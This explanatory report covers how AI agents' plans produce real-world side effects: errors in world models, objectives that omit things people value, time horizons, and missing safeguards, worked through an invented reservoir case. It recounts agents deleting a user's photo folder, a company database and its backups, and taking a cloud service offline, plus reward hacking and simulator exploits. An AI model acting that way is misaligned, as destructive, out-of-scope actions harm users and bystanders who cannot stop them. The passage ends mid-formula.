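# Side effects of AI decisions in the real world: how errors in simulation, goals, time horizon and reasoning become harm

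## How a plan made by an AI can do harm when it is carried out

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions and carries them out, such as a robot, a trading program, or a language model with permission to run commands on somebody's computer. An agent usually plans before it acts, by predicting the results of its possible actions and picking the ones whose predicted results best meet its goal. A plan can meet that goal and still do damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 documented incidents with AI systems, from chatbots to agents that work almost unattended. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop, and a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs disappeared.

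The loss of the photographs is a side effect, an undesired effect of an AI's action in addition to the intended one. Researchers disagree about where side effects usually come from, and what engineers should fix depends on the answer.

### How an agent arrives at a plan

An invented example shows the parts of a plan. A power company puts an agent in charge of a reservoir's gates and tells it to produce as much electricity as possible. The state of the reservoir at any hour includes the water level, the flow of the incoming river and the weather. The agent's actions are the possible gate settings. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict the next state from the present state and an action. Its objective is the quantity it tries to maximize, here megawatt-hours.

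The reservoir's world model is a simulator that engineers wrote to represent the real river. Other agents learn their world models from data. A language model may have a world model that nobody built. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the text such a model learns from is full of events, actions and their consequences, so practice at predicting the next word is also practice at predicting what happens next. Zhu adds that a plausible continuation may be an inaccurate forecast, especially for unfamiliar actions or over long periods. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have some predictive model, though it may be very inaccurate about rare events.

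The agent plans by searching. It runs many candidate sequences of gate settings through the world model, adds up the predicted electricity for each, and keeps the best sequence. Zhu describes the usual practice, in which the agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes what happened, and plans again. Frequent replanning corrects many small prediction errors, provided the agent's sensors detect them.

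The agent also needs a rule for comparing electricity today with electricity next month. The standard device is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a result shrinks with each step into the future. If $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

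Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. As a rule of thumb, γ = 1 − 1/T suits an agent that expects to operate for about T steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to roughly two seconds. A designer can also stop counting rewards after a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon, so that anything later has no weight.

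The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. For example, if the water is above a certain mark and rain is falling, the policy may be to open the second gate halfway. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total. The agent computes that expectation over the futures its world model generates, and it counts only what the objective includes, up to the end of the horizon. The policy is therefore optimal only given that world model, objective and horizon, and the actual river plays no part until the policy is carried out.

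### What execution adds

A bad run in a simulator does no harm because the engineer can reset the simulator. Zhu points out that real environments may offer no easy way to try again.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often damage done by AI coding agents is hard to repair. They gathered 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, and another 29% took the user considerable work to undo. In 42% of cases, the damage reached files outside the project the agent was supposed to be working on.

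The harm can also reach people who don't use the agent. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never used Kiro and could not stop it. Speed makes harm harder to prevent, even for people who are watching the agent. In another incident the paper describes, a coding agent deleted a company's working database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

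Replanning should help when an agent sees the damage, but often it does not. Among the reports in which the agent's reaction was clear, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of the agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Both collections contain only publicly reported incidents, so their percentages do not show how common such harm is among all the tasks that agents perform.

### Side effects and their properties

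The definition of a side effect used here comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020). It excludes damage from deliberate attacks on the system and separates side effects from the broader problem of giving an AI the wrong goal. In the paper's example, self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to hit obstacles, as their owners wanted. But they stood still in front of seagulls that refused to move, because the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward can startle a bird.

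Side effects differ in ways that decide what anyone can do about them. Saisubramanian and her co-authors distinguish seven properties.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car splashes pedestrians; a car misses a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Paint covers a mark on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
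| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes a box dirties rugs, in a house full of rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's camera shows the scratch, or does not |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or leaves it intact | The car stuck behind seagulls never arrives; the car that splashes people does |

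The cases in the last two rows cause the most trouble in practice. A side effect that blocks the task is revealed by the failure, but if the task succeeds, the agent's own measure of success doesn't reveal the problem, and designers have a hard time spotting it in advance. An agent can also observe an effect without recognising it as bad, as when a robot has a perfect image of the scratch it made but no information that people mind scratches.

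The table does not distinguish immediate side effects from delayed ones. Saisubramanian and her co-authors mention only near the end of their paper that the side effects of systems that give advice or recommendations, on health or the climate for instance, may not be immediate. This distinction should be added to the other seven, because delayed harm gives no warning while the plan can still be changed. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* retells an extreme case from Stanisław Lem, in which an AI whose goal is to stop population growth recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a certain treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes whose combination is dangerous, long after everybody has judged the advice to be sound.

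Harm may surface late because people don't notice the damage when it happens or because the damage takes years to build up. Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' data that covered when the harm was noticed, users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases and only later in 10%. In 8%, the person affected never noticed, and a security researcher reported the problem. Unnoticed damage seldom produces a report, so the true share of late discoveries is probably higher. Such collections include hardly any cases of damage that builds up slowly.

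### Four errors at one reservoir

Suppose the agent at the reservoir makes four errors. The case and its numbers are invented. The reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres of water, and the agent plans one season at a time.

The first harm occurs within hours. The company's documents state that the river can rise 6 feet at the bridge in the town downstream before it enters the streets. Early in its planning, the agent misreads this as 6 metres. Every later step is correct. The agent calculates that a full release through the turbines will raise the river by 2.5 metres, and it approves the release because 2.5 is less than 6. Six feet is about 1.8 metres, so the river rises some 70 centimetres above the limit and floods the streets. Replanning does not correct the error, because the agent's gauges are at the dam, where they cannot detect the flood, and the electricity figures look excellent.

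Fish begin to die in the same week, and the release schedule would kill them even if the units were correct. Turbines waste water at low flow, so the most productive schedule runs them at full flow for part of the day and shuts the gates for the rest. Between releases, the riverbed below the dam dries out, and so do the eggs that fish have laid in the gravel. The objective counts megawatt-hours but leaves out harm to fish. A biologist at the river would see the damage within days, but the company may not hear of it until a few years later, when anglers complain that the river is empty.

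Nothing else goes wrong until a large storm comes, which may be next month or in ten years. Water falling from a greater height yields more electricity, so the agent keeps the reservoir as full as its simulator indicates is safe. Engineers built that simulator from two decades of mild weather, and the worst storm it generates brings in 5 million cubic metres. The agent leaves room for 6 million. A real storm then delivers 20 million in two days. The turbines can pass 5 million in that time and the spare room takes 6 million, so the other 9 million pours over the spillway into the valley. Nothing would have spilled if the agent had left room for 15 million, but by the time the gauges show the size of the storm, it is too late to make that room.

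The slowest harm comes from silt. Mud carried by the river sinks in the still water of the reservoir and takes up another half a million cubic metres of storage every year. Operators could flush much of it out by lowering the water and opening the bottom gates for a week, but they would lose a week's electricity. The agent plans for a single season, in which flushing brings only that loss, so it never flushes. After forty years the silt fills a fifth of the reservoir. A longer horizon would not be enough to change the decision if the discount factor were low. At 0.9 per year, a megawatt-hour lost in forty years counts for about 0.015 of one lost today. The harm doesn't show on any particular day, and each season's plan looks as good as the one before it.

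Correcting one of these errors does not prevent the harms caused by the others. Simulating storms perfectly would not protect the fish, for example, and adding fish to the objective would not correct the mix-up between feet and metres. The categories can also overlap. The silt problem could be attributed either to a time horizon that is too short or to an objective that omits the reservoir's value to the next generation.

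Another view is that the four errors are ordinary and the fault lies in the lack of safeguards against them. The agent's schedule went straight from the computer to the gate motors. An engineer who read it first might have noticed the 6 metres. A float switch at the town bridge could have closed the gates at 1.8 metres, whatever the plan required, and a fixed rule about spare room in the storm season would have made the simulator's overly optimistic predictions matter much less.

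### Earlier lists of AI failures

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and by whether the cause was someone's intent, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or its own development. Mistakes after release include undetected bugs, design mistakes, misaligned goals, misheard commands, and commands that a user gave without thinking them through. All four errors at the reservoir fall into this one category. Yampolskiy had little reason to divide it further, since he considered deliberately malicious AI the most important problem.

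Turchin and Denkenberger divide technical errors more finely, ranking them from low level to high level. The list starts with hardware faults, such as a single flipped bit in the stored goal, followed by bugs in the code, design limitations that the first programmers left behind and that lie dormant for years, and conflicts between parts of the system. They wrote it for a single AI that has taken control of the world, and some entries, such as messages from an alien AI, do not apply to present systems. Their observation that real accidents usually combine errors on several levels is more useful for these systems. Those levels range from absent regulation and short-sighted management to programmers and operators. They argue that most accidents still have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it.

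*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts unintentional harm by its source. The agent may misinterpret a goal or pursue a measurable stand-in for it too hard. The operator may assign too broad a task, such as "resolve all complaints". Outside content, such as a web page with hidden instructions, may also redirect the agent. Sorting harm this way helps an investigator decide whom or what to examine, but it doesn't show which source causes most of the harm.

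There are five competing explanations of how such a plan does harm. The first is that the agent's picture of the world is wrong, as with the storms. The second is that the objective leaves out something people care about, as with the fish. The third is that the agent looks ahead over a different period from the people who live with the results. The fourth is that nobody catches a mistake in reasoning, and later steps build on it. The fifth is that errors of all these kinds will keep happening, and the harm comes from a lack of safeguards to stop them.

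## First view: the AI's picture of the world is wrong

An agent chooses actions by comparing their predicted results, so a false prediction can lead it to cause harm even when its objective is exactly what people want. Suppose the power company had told the reservoir agent to avoid floods no matter how much electricity it had to give up. The agent would still have left too little room for the great storm, because its simulator never generated one of that size. According to the first view, most side effects arise this way, and better world models would prevent them.

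### Seagulls and a sleeping woman

The cars that stopped for seagulls in Boston belonged to nuTonomy, which had earlier tested its driverless taxis in Singapore. According to The Drive's *NuTonomy's Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*, the cars could ignore a single gull because it was small, but their software mistook a dozen together for one large object. The cars had not encountered such flocks in Singapore. Quartz's *Seagulls* repeats Bloomberg's different explanation, that the electric cars were so quiet that the birds stayed where they were. Engineers then programmed the cars to creep forward and startle the birds.

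According to The Drive, the cars misjudged what was in the road, while according to Bloomberg, they did not predict how the birds would react. In both accounts, the error was in the world model. Neither report mentions a change to the cars' goal, and avoiding obstacles remained a sensible goal after the repair.

Saisubramanian and colleagues use the case to argue that a side effect doesn't prove an AI system has misaligned values, though they accept that misaligned values make side effects more likely. An agent with a legitimate objective can also cause side effects when its knowledge is incomplete or its surroundings differ from those it was trained for. They also mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that had the harmless goal of removing dust, but caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. The problem emerged only after the company began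 selling the robots in Asia.

Their notion of incomplete knowledge is wider than a faulty world model, though. It also covers the car that splashes pedestrians, because nothing in the car's model indicates that people dislike being splashed. The car may predict the splash perfectly and still drive through the puddle. The fault is in its objective, so such cases don't support the first view.

### How small errors add up

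The gulls and the vacuum cleaner involve crude errors, which engineers can find and fix. A stronger argument for the first view is that tiny errors may be enough to cause harm. The standard result on this, the simulation lemma, limits how far a policy's predicted value can be from its true value. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on how agents explore.

Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy. From state $s$, the true probability of moving to state $s'$ is $P(s'|s)$, and the world model's estimate is $\hat P(s'|s)$. The total variation distance between the two is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the true chance of a storm tomorrow is 2% and the model's estimate is 1.9%, with the missing 0.1 percentage points added to "no storm", the distance is 0.001. Suppose also that this distance is at most ε in every state, that the reward at each step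 is between 0 and $R$, that the model's rewards are correct, and that the discount factor is γ.

Let $V(s)$ be the true expected total of discounted rewards from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the predicted total. Each equals the reward now plus the discounted average of what follows:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\,V(s')$$

$$\hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\hat V(s')$$

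Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting the term $\gamma \sum \hat P\,V$ then splits the difference into two parts:

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat P\big)(s'|s)\,V(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the error that the model makes in the present step. No state can be worth less than 0 or more than $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$. Misplacing a share ε of the probability therefore changes the average by at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand sum carries over the errors of later steps. It is an average of gaps between true and predicted values, so it cannot exceed the largest such gap in any state. Calling that largest gap $D$ gives

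$$D \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice because one wrongly predicted outcome can lose the agent all of its future reward, and because the agent faces that risk at every step.

Let ε = 0.001 and $R$ = 1, so that the model misplaces one part in a thousand. With γ = 0.9, the greatest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.09, or 0.9% of it. With γ = 0.99, the greatest possible value is 100 and the bound is 9.9, or 9.9% of it. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the agent that looks further ahead can be wrong by a share of the greatest possible value that is eleven times as large.

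The lemma's bound is too large when the agent looks very far ahead. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the recursive step, which adds a new error at every moment, even in futures where the prediction has already gone wrong. The errors eventually add up to a probability of more than 1. Lobel and Parr derived the exact worst case, which in this report's notation is a share $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)$ of the greatest possible value.

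| Discount factor | Steps that count, roughly | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Lobel and Parr also built an example that reaches the exact bound, and if the model and reality are swapped, it describes an irreversible accident. In the model, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but in reality each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. No prediction is off by more than a thousandth, but the agent has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps.

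All these figures are upper bounds, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and an error about a state the agent never visits has no effect. Where the errors lie can matter more than their average size. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a maze of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them and entirely wrong in the fourth. A learning method that relied on the model equally in every room failed. A method that relied on it less where its errors were large did better than learning without a model.

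### Why searching for the best plan makes it worse

The lemma covers a policy fixed in advance, but a planning agent uses its model to choose the policy. Lobel and Parr show that the possible loss then doubles, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one. Worse, the agent is more likely to choose plans that its model overrates.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one the model overrated. On average, the model overestimates the chosen plan by 1.5 standard deviations when there are 10 plans and by 3.2 when there are 1,000. If the reservoir agent's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 200 megawatt-hours, the schedule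 with the highest forecast among 1,000 equally good ones will produce, on average, about 640 megawatt-hours less than forecast.

Searching through more plans raises the overestimate slowly, to about 4.9 standard deviations among a million plans. The overestimate shrinks when some plans are much better than others, since a plan can then be chosen because it is better. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after finding a mistake in their original simulation.

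The same mechanism causes side effects, not just a shortfall in electricity, when the objective counts a harm that the model fails to predict. If the reservoir agent's objective subtracts a large penalty for every flooded house, a schedule that will flood houses can be chosen only if the model misses the flood. When that happens, the schedule has an advantage over the safe ones, because it doesn't give up electricity to leave room for storm water. The search therefore tends to discard dangerous plans whose harm the model predicts and keep those whose harm it misses. This is the best argument for the first view, because it applies even to an agent with a perfect objective and a model that is right about nearly everything.

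*SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, adds that the overrated plans typically lie outside the recorded driving from which the model learned. Adding plans to the search can therefore help or hurt. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved a bound with two opposing parts. As the set of permitted policies grows, the best policy in it comes closer to the true optimum, but the largest gap between a policy's predicted and true value can only stay the same or grow.

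*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all as equally good. This holds even if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies. However, the misranked policies may differ only trivially in performance, and the paper notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

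Experiments show that the effect can be large. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied planners that control simulated robots using a learned model of what the camera will show. The planner tries thousands of action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final image is closest to an image of the goal. When a plan failed, the researchers used the planner's own scoring rule to score a solution they knew worked. If this solution scored better than the failed plan, the search had missed it, and if it scored worse, the scoring was wrong.

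On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the rule never preferred the known solution. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The researchers then tested whether the rule or the predictions were at fault. They used AUROC, the probability that a rule scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The rule scored 0.94 on images of what actually happened but 0.54 on the model's predictions of the same images, which means the objective was sound but the world model's errors made it almost useless.

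The same paper also contains evidence against the first view. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another were failures of search, in which the model would have favoured a good plan but the planner never tried it. A different search method also does not always find more of the model's errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task, and all of them overestimated their reward by similar amounts. A planner that followed the model's gradients, which might lead it straight to the errors, overestimated slightly more than the others at longer range. Combined with random sampling, it was no worse than sampling alone. Part of the overestimate came from how the researchers had fitted the value estimates rather than from selection.

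Hand-written simulators also have errors that a learner can exploit. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders built shelters, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to get over the walls. Real physics doesn't allow this, but the simulator let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground. The trick harmed no one, and it would probably just make a real robot fail at its task. A simulator that leaves out a hazard is more dangerous than one that leaves out a law of motion, because a plan can work as intended and still do damage along the way.

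### Blind spots

An agent cannot learn to avoid a hazard that its simulator cannot represent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2018) studies "blind spots", cases in which real situations that call for different actions look identical in the simulator. At the reservoir, the simulator might record rainfall and water level but not whether the ground is frozen. Frozen ground absorbs little, so the same rain sends far more water into the river. The agent, however, learns the same response to a storm whether the ground is frozen or soft.

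More practice in the simulator doesn't remove a blind spot, because the agent has met what looks like the same storm thousands of times and has no statistical sign that anything is unfamiliar. Learned models can develop the same weakness if they keep only the information that helps to predict reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe.

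The missing distinction has to come from outside the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used people's demonstrations and corrections to train a second program that predicts where the blind spots are, so that the agent can get help there. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such feedback takes a lot of people's time and may be biased or late. People and the agent may also describe the same situation in different terms.

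### Randomised simulators

When engineers can't make a simulator exact, they can use domain randomisation, which gives each training run a slightly different simulated world, with different friction, weights, delays, lighting or colours. A policy that works in all of these worlds can't depend on the errors of any one of them, and the real world may fall within the range of variation it has learned to handle. At the reservoir, the engineers would train the agent on storms of many sizes, including some far larger than any on record.

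Randomisation has worked for some tasks since 2017. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes an early system trained only on randomised synthetic images that could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. It also describes a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough. Its engineers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

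*RoboRender* (2026) compared three kinds of training on real robots. Robots trained in a plain simulator succeeded in about 10% of attempts. Randomising the simulator's appearance doubled that to about 20%, but most attempts still failed. Replacing the simulator's pictures with photorealistic video from a generative model raised success to 71%, and only robots trained this way ever succeeded at tasks that involved opening things.

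There are two reasons for these limits. First, engineers can randomise only the quantities they have thought of, and *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that the robot can adapt only to changes in those. Second, varying the numbers in a physics engine doesn't change its equations. *World Models* (2026) gives the example of an engine that treats all bodies as rigid. Such an engine can't simulate a soft object like a sponge, whatever values engineers choose for friction and weight.

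### Pessimistic planning

Pessimistic planning leaves the world model as it is and makes the agent avoid plans about which the model is uncertain. The planner replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with a lower one:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, U(s,a)$$

Here $U$ measures how uncertain the model is about action $a$ in state $s$, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the usual way to obtain $U$, which is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the penalty is largest for the unfamiliar plans that a search is most likely to overrate.

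Disagreement between models is an imperfect measure of ignorance. It can also reflect chance in the environment, which more data would not remove. And it misses blind spots the models share. If none of them has information about frozen ground, they will all make the same wrong forecast.

He and Xu conclude from work on worst-case training that this kind of pessimism helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. Researchers disagree about whether agents need an explicit penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses estimates of uncertainty to train real robots from recorded data, but the 2025 paper on long-horizon learning proposes dropping explicit conservatism.

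A planner can also be cautious without measuring uncertainty. Arumugam and colleagues had an agent plan as though some of its actions would be random. A plan that still works under that assumption can't depend on a narrow error in the model. In small randomly generated problems, a moderate amount of this randomness improved the agent's results in the true environment. Making the agent plan less far ahead produced a similar gain.

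Jia and colleagues went further and stopped using the model to choose actions. For each task, they retrieved the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations and carried out the average of their actions. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the model to choose among the retrieved demonstrations solved 87 at most. On the block-pushing task, where the model was accurate, using it to search from the demonstrations worked better. So caution helps when the model is poor but worsens results when it is good, and an engineer has to find out which case applies.

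### Real data, and what remains of the gap

The remaining remedy is to bring in real-world measurements, which engineers can use to correct the simulator. ASAP, a 2025 system described by He and Xu, compares a humanoid robot's real movements with the simulated ones, learns the difference, adds it to the simulator, and trains the robot again. Engineers can also train on real and simulated experience together. *Physical AI* reports one such study, in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%.

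Even with these improvements, a gap remains between simulation and reality. SplatSim, a 2025 system that He and Xu cover, builds its simulated scenes from images of real ones. Robots trained in these scenes succeeded in 86% of real attempts, compared with 97.5% for robots trained on real data. *ARSTAG* (2026) generated simulated demonstrations for seven tasks of grasping, placing and stacking. One common type of policy trained on them succeeded in 57.5% to 77.5% of attempts on a real robot, and a large pretrained model reached 92.5% at grasping a brick. Stacking small blocks and inserting screws remained difficult.

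Better images have considerably narrowed the visual part of the gap between simulation and reality, but they don't help with physical problems such as a jammed screw. The remaining gap is largely in contact and touch. Forces change abruptly when two hard surfaces meet, and they depend on tiny irregularities that no standard description of a robot records.

These percentages deserve some caution. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transferring robot skills. Only 15 of the papers combined a proper comparison with a report of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them. The percentages also measure whether the robot finished its task, not whether it caused side effects, so a robot that scratches the table while opening the drawer counts as a success.

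## Second view: the objective leaves something out

According to the second view, most side effects arise because people give an agent an objective that omits something they care about, and the agent sacrifices the omitted thing whenever doing so improves its score. For example, a robot that scratches the table while opening a drawer may have predicted the scratch perfectly. If its objective counts only open drawers, the scratch doesn't lower its score, and a better world model would not make it more careful. Supporters also make the stronger claim that a better world model can increase the harm, because it gives the agent more ways to raise its score by sacrificing what the objective omits.

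The fish below the reservoir illustrate the stronger claim. Suppose an early version of the simulator treated the turbines as equally efficient at every flow. The agent would have released water steadily, and the eggs would have survived. Once engineers correct this error, the agent switches to releasing water in bursts, which kills the fish even though the simulator is now more accurate.

### Bottles, wishes and a vase

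Wiener (1960) raised this worry long before modern AI, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum output. The factory produces so many bottles that nobody will buy them, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also considered a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

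Wiener warned of disaster when people communicate their purpose to a machine incompletely and it acts so fast and so irrevocably that they can't intervene before it finishes. In that case, he wrote, they had better be sure that the machine has the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned this warning into a research problem for machine learning. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such harm. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no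 reason to protect the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain. The disruption will usually be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

Amodei and his co-authors separated this problem from false beliefs, because when the objective is wrong, harm follows even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They also separated it from reward hacking. The robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, whereas an agent that hacks its reward scores well without doing the task, as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera so that it sees no mess.

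### Why an omission becomes expensive

A proxy objective stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. Almost every objective is a proxy, and many do no harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved conditions under which a proxy must eventually do harm.

In this model, the world is described by a list of attributes that people value, such as electricity, fish and dry streets. The true value $U$ rises with every attribute. A second function, $C$, also rises with every attribute and represents the resources that a state of the world uses up. Only states with $C \le 0$ are possible, so once resources run out, no attribute can rise unless another falls. Each attribute also has a floor that it cannot fall below. The agent maximizes a proxy that rises with the attributes it includes and does not depend on the others.

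The first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its floor. If some omitted attribute were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy names. The new state would be possible and have a higher proxy score, so the agent would not have settled there. The argument holds for every omitted attribute, whatever search method the agent uses.

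The second theorem concerns how bad the final state can be. For any level of value $u$, however low, the agent will end up below $u$ if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and the set of possible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Compactness guarantees that one of these states has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the agent can again lower an omitted attribute and raise a named one, which gives a still higher score. The new state scores higher than every possible state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$. An agent that seeks the highest possible score will therefore end up below $u$.

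For example, suppose $x$ is electricity, $y$ is the health of the river, and the true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so people value both with diminishing returns. The proxy is $\sqrt{x}$, and resources limit $x + y$ to 10.

| State | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spare resources used up | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent finished | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
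| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

At first the agent draws on resources that nobody was using, and the true value doubles. When these run out at (9, 1), it can continue only by taking from the river. Moving a small amount from $y$ to $x$ now adds value at a rate of 1/6 and destroys it at a rate of 1/2, but the agent counts only the gain. By the end, the proxy has risen by another 0.16 and the true value has fallen by 0.84.

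Even so, people finish with a true value of 3.16, more than the 2 they started with. The river's health can't fall below zero here, and losing all of it lowers the true value by only 1, so the theorem's severe conclusion doesn't apply. The result is worse if the agent starts at (5, 5), where all the resources are already in good use. Every step it takes then lowers the true value, from 4.47 to 3.16. The result is worse still if people can't live without $y$, which we can represent by replacing $\sqrt{y}$ with the natural logarithm of $y$. The true value is then 1 at the start and 3 at (9, 1), but −1.4 at (9.99, 0.01), and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero.

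Other changes remove the harm. If the true value were simply $x + y$, the loss from each unit taken from the river would equal the gain, and the total would stay at 10. An agent that could keep every omitted attribute constant would do only good, which is the idea behind impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that includes whatever matters most at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react. An agent that stopped at (9, 1) would also avoid the damage, since the theorem is about agents that optimise to the end.

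The model contains no prediction errors. The agent reaches exactly the states it aims for, so a more accurate picture of the world can't help, and a less accurate one might have made the agent stop earlier.

### How much an objective would have to contain

A newer theorem quantifies the missing information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment completely and pursues a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They compare it with one that knows nothing about the world or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly safe. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set no higher than the value of such uninformed behaviour.

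To stay above the threshold $V$, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2 \frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

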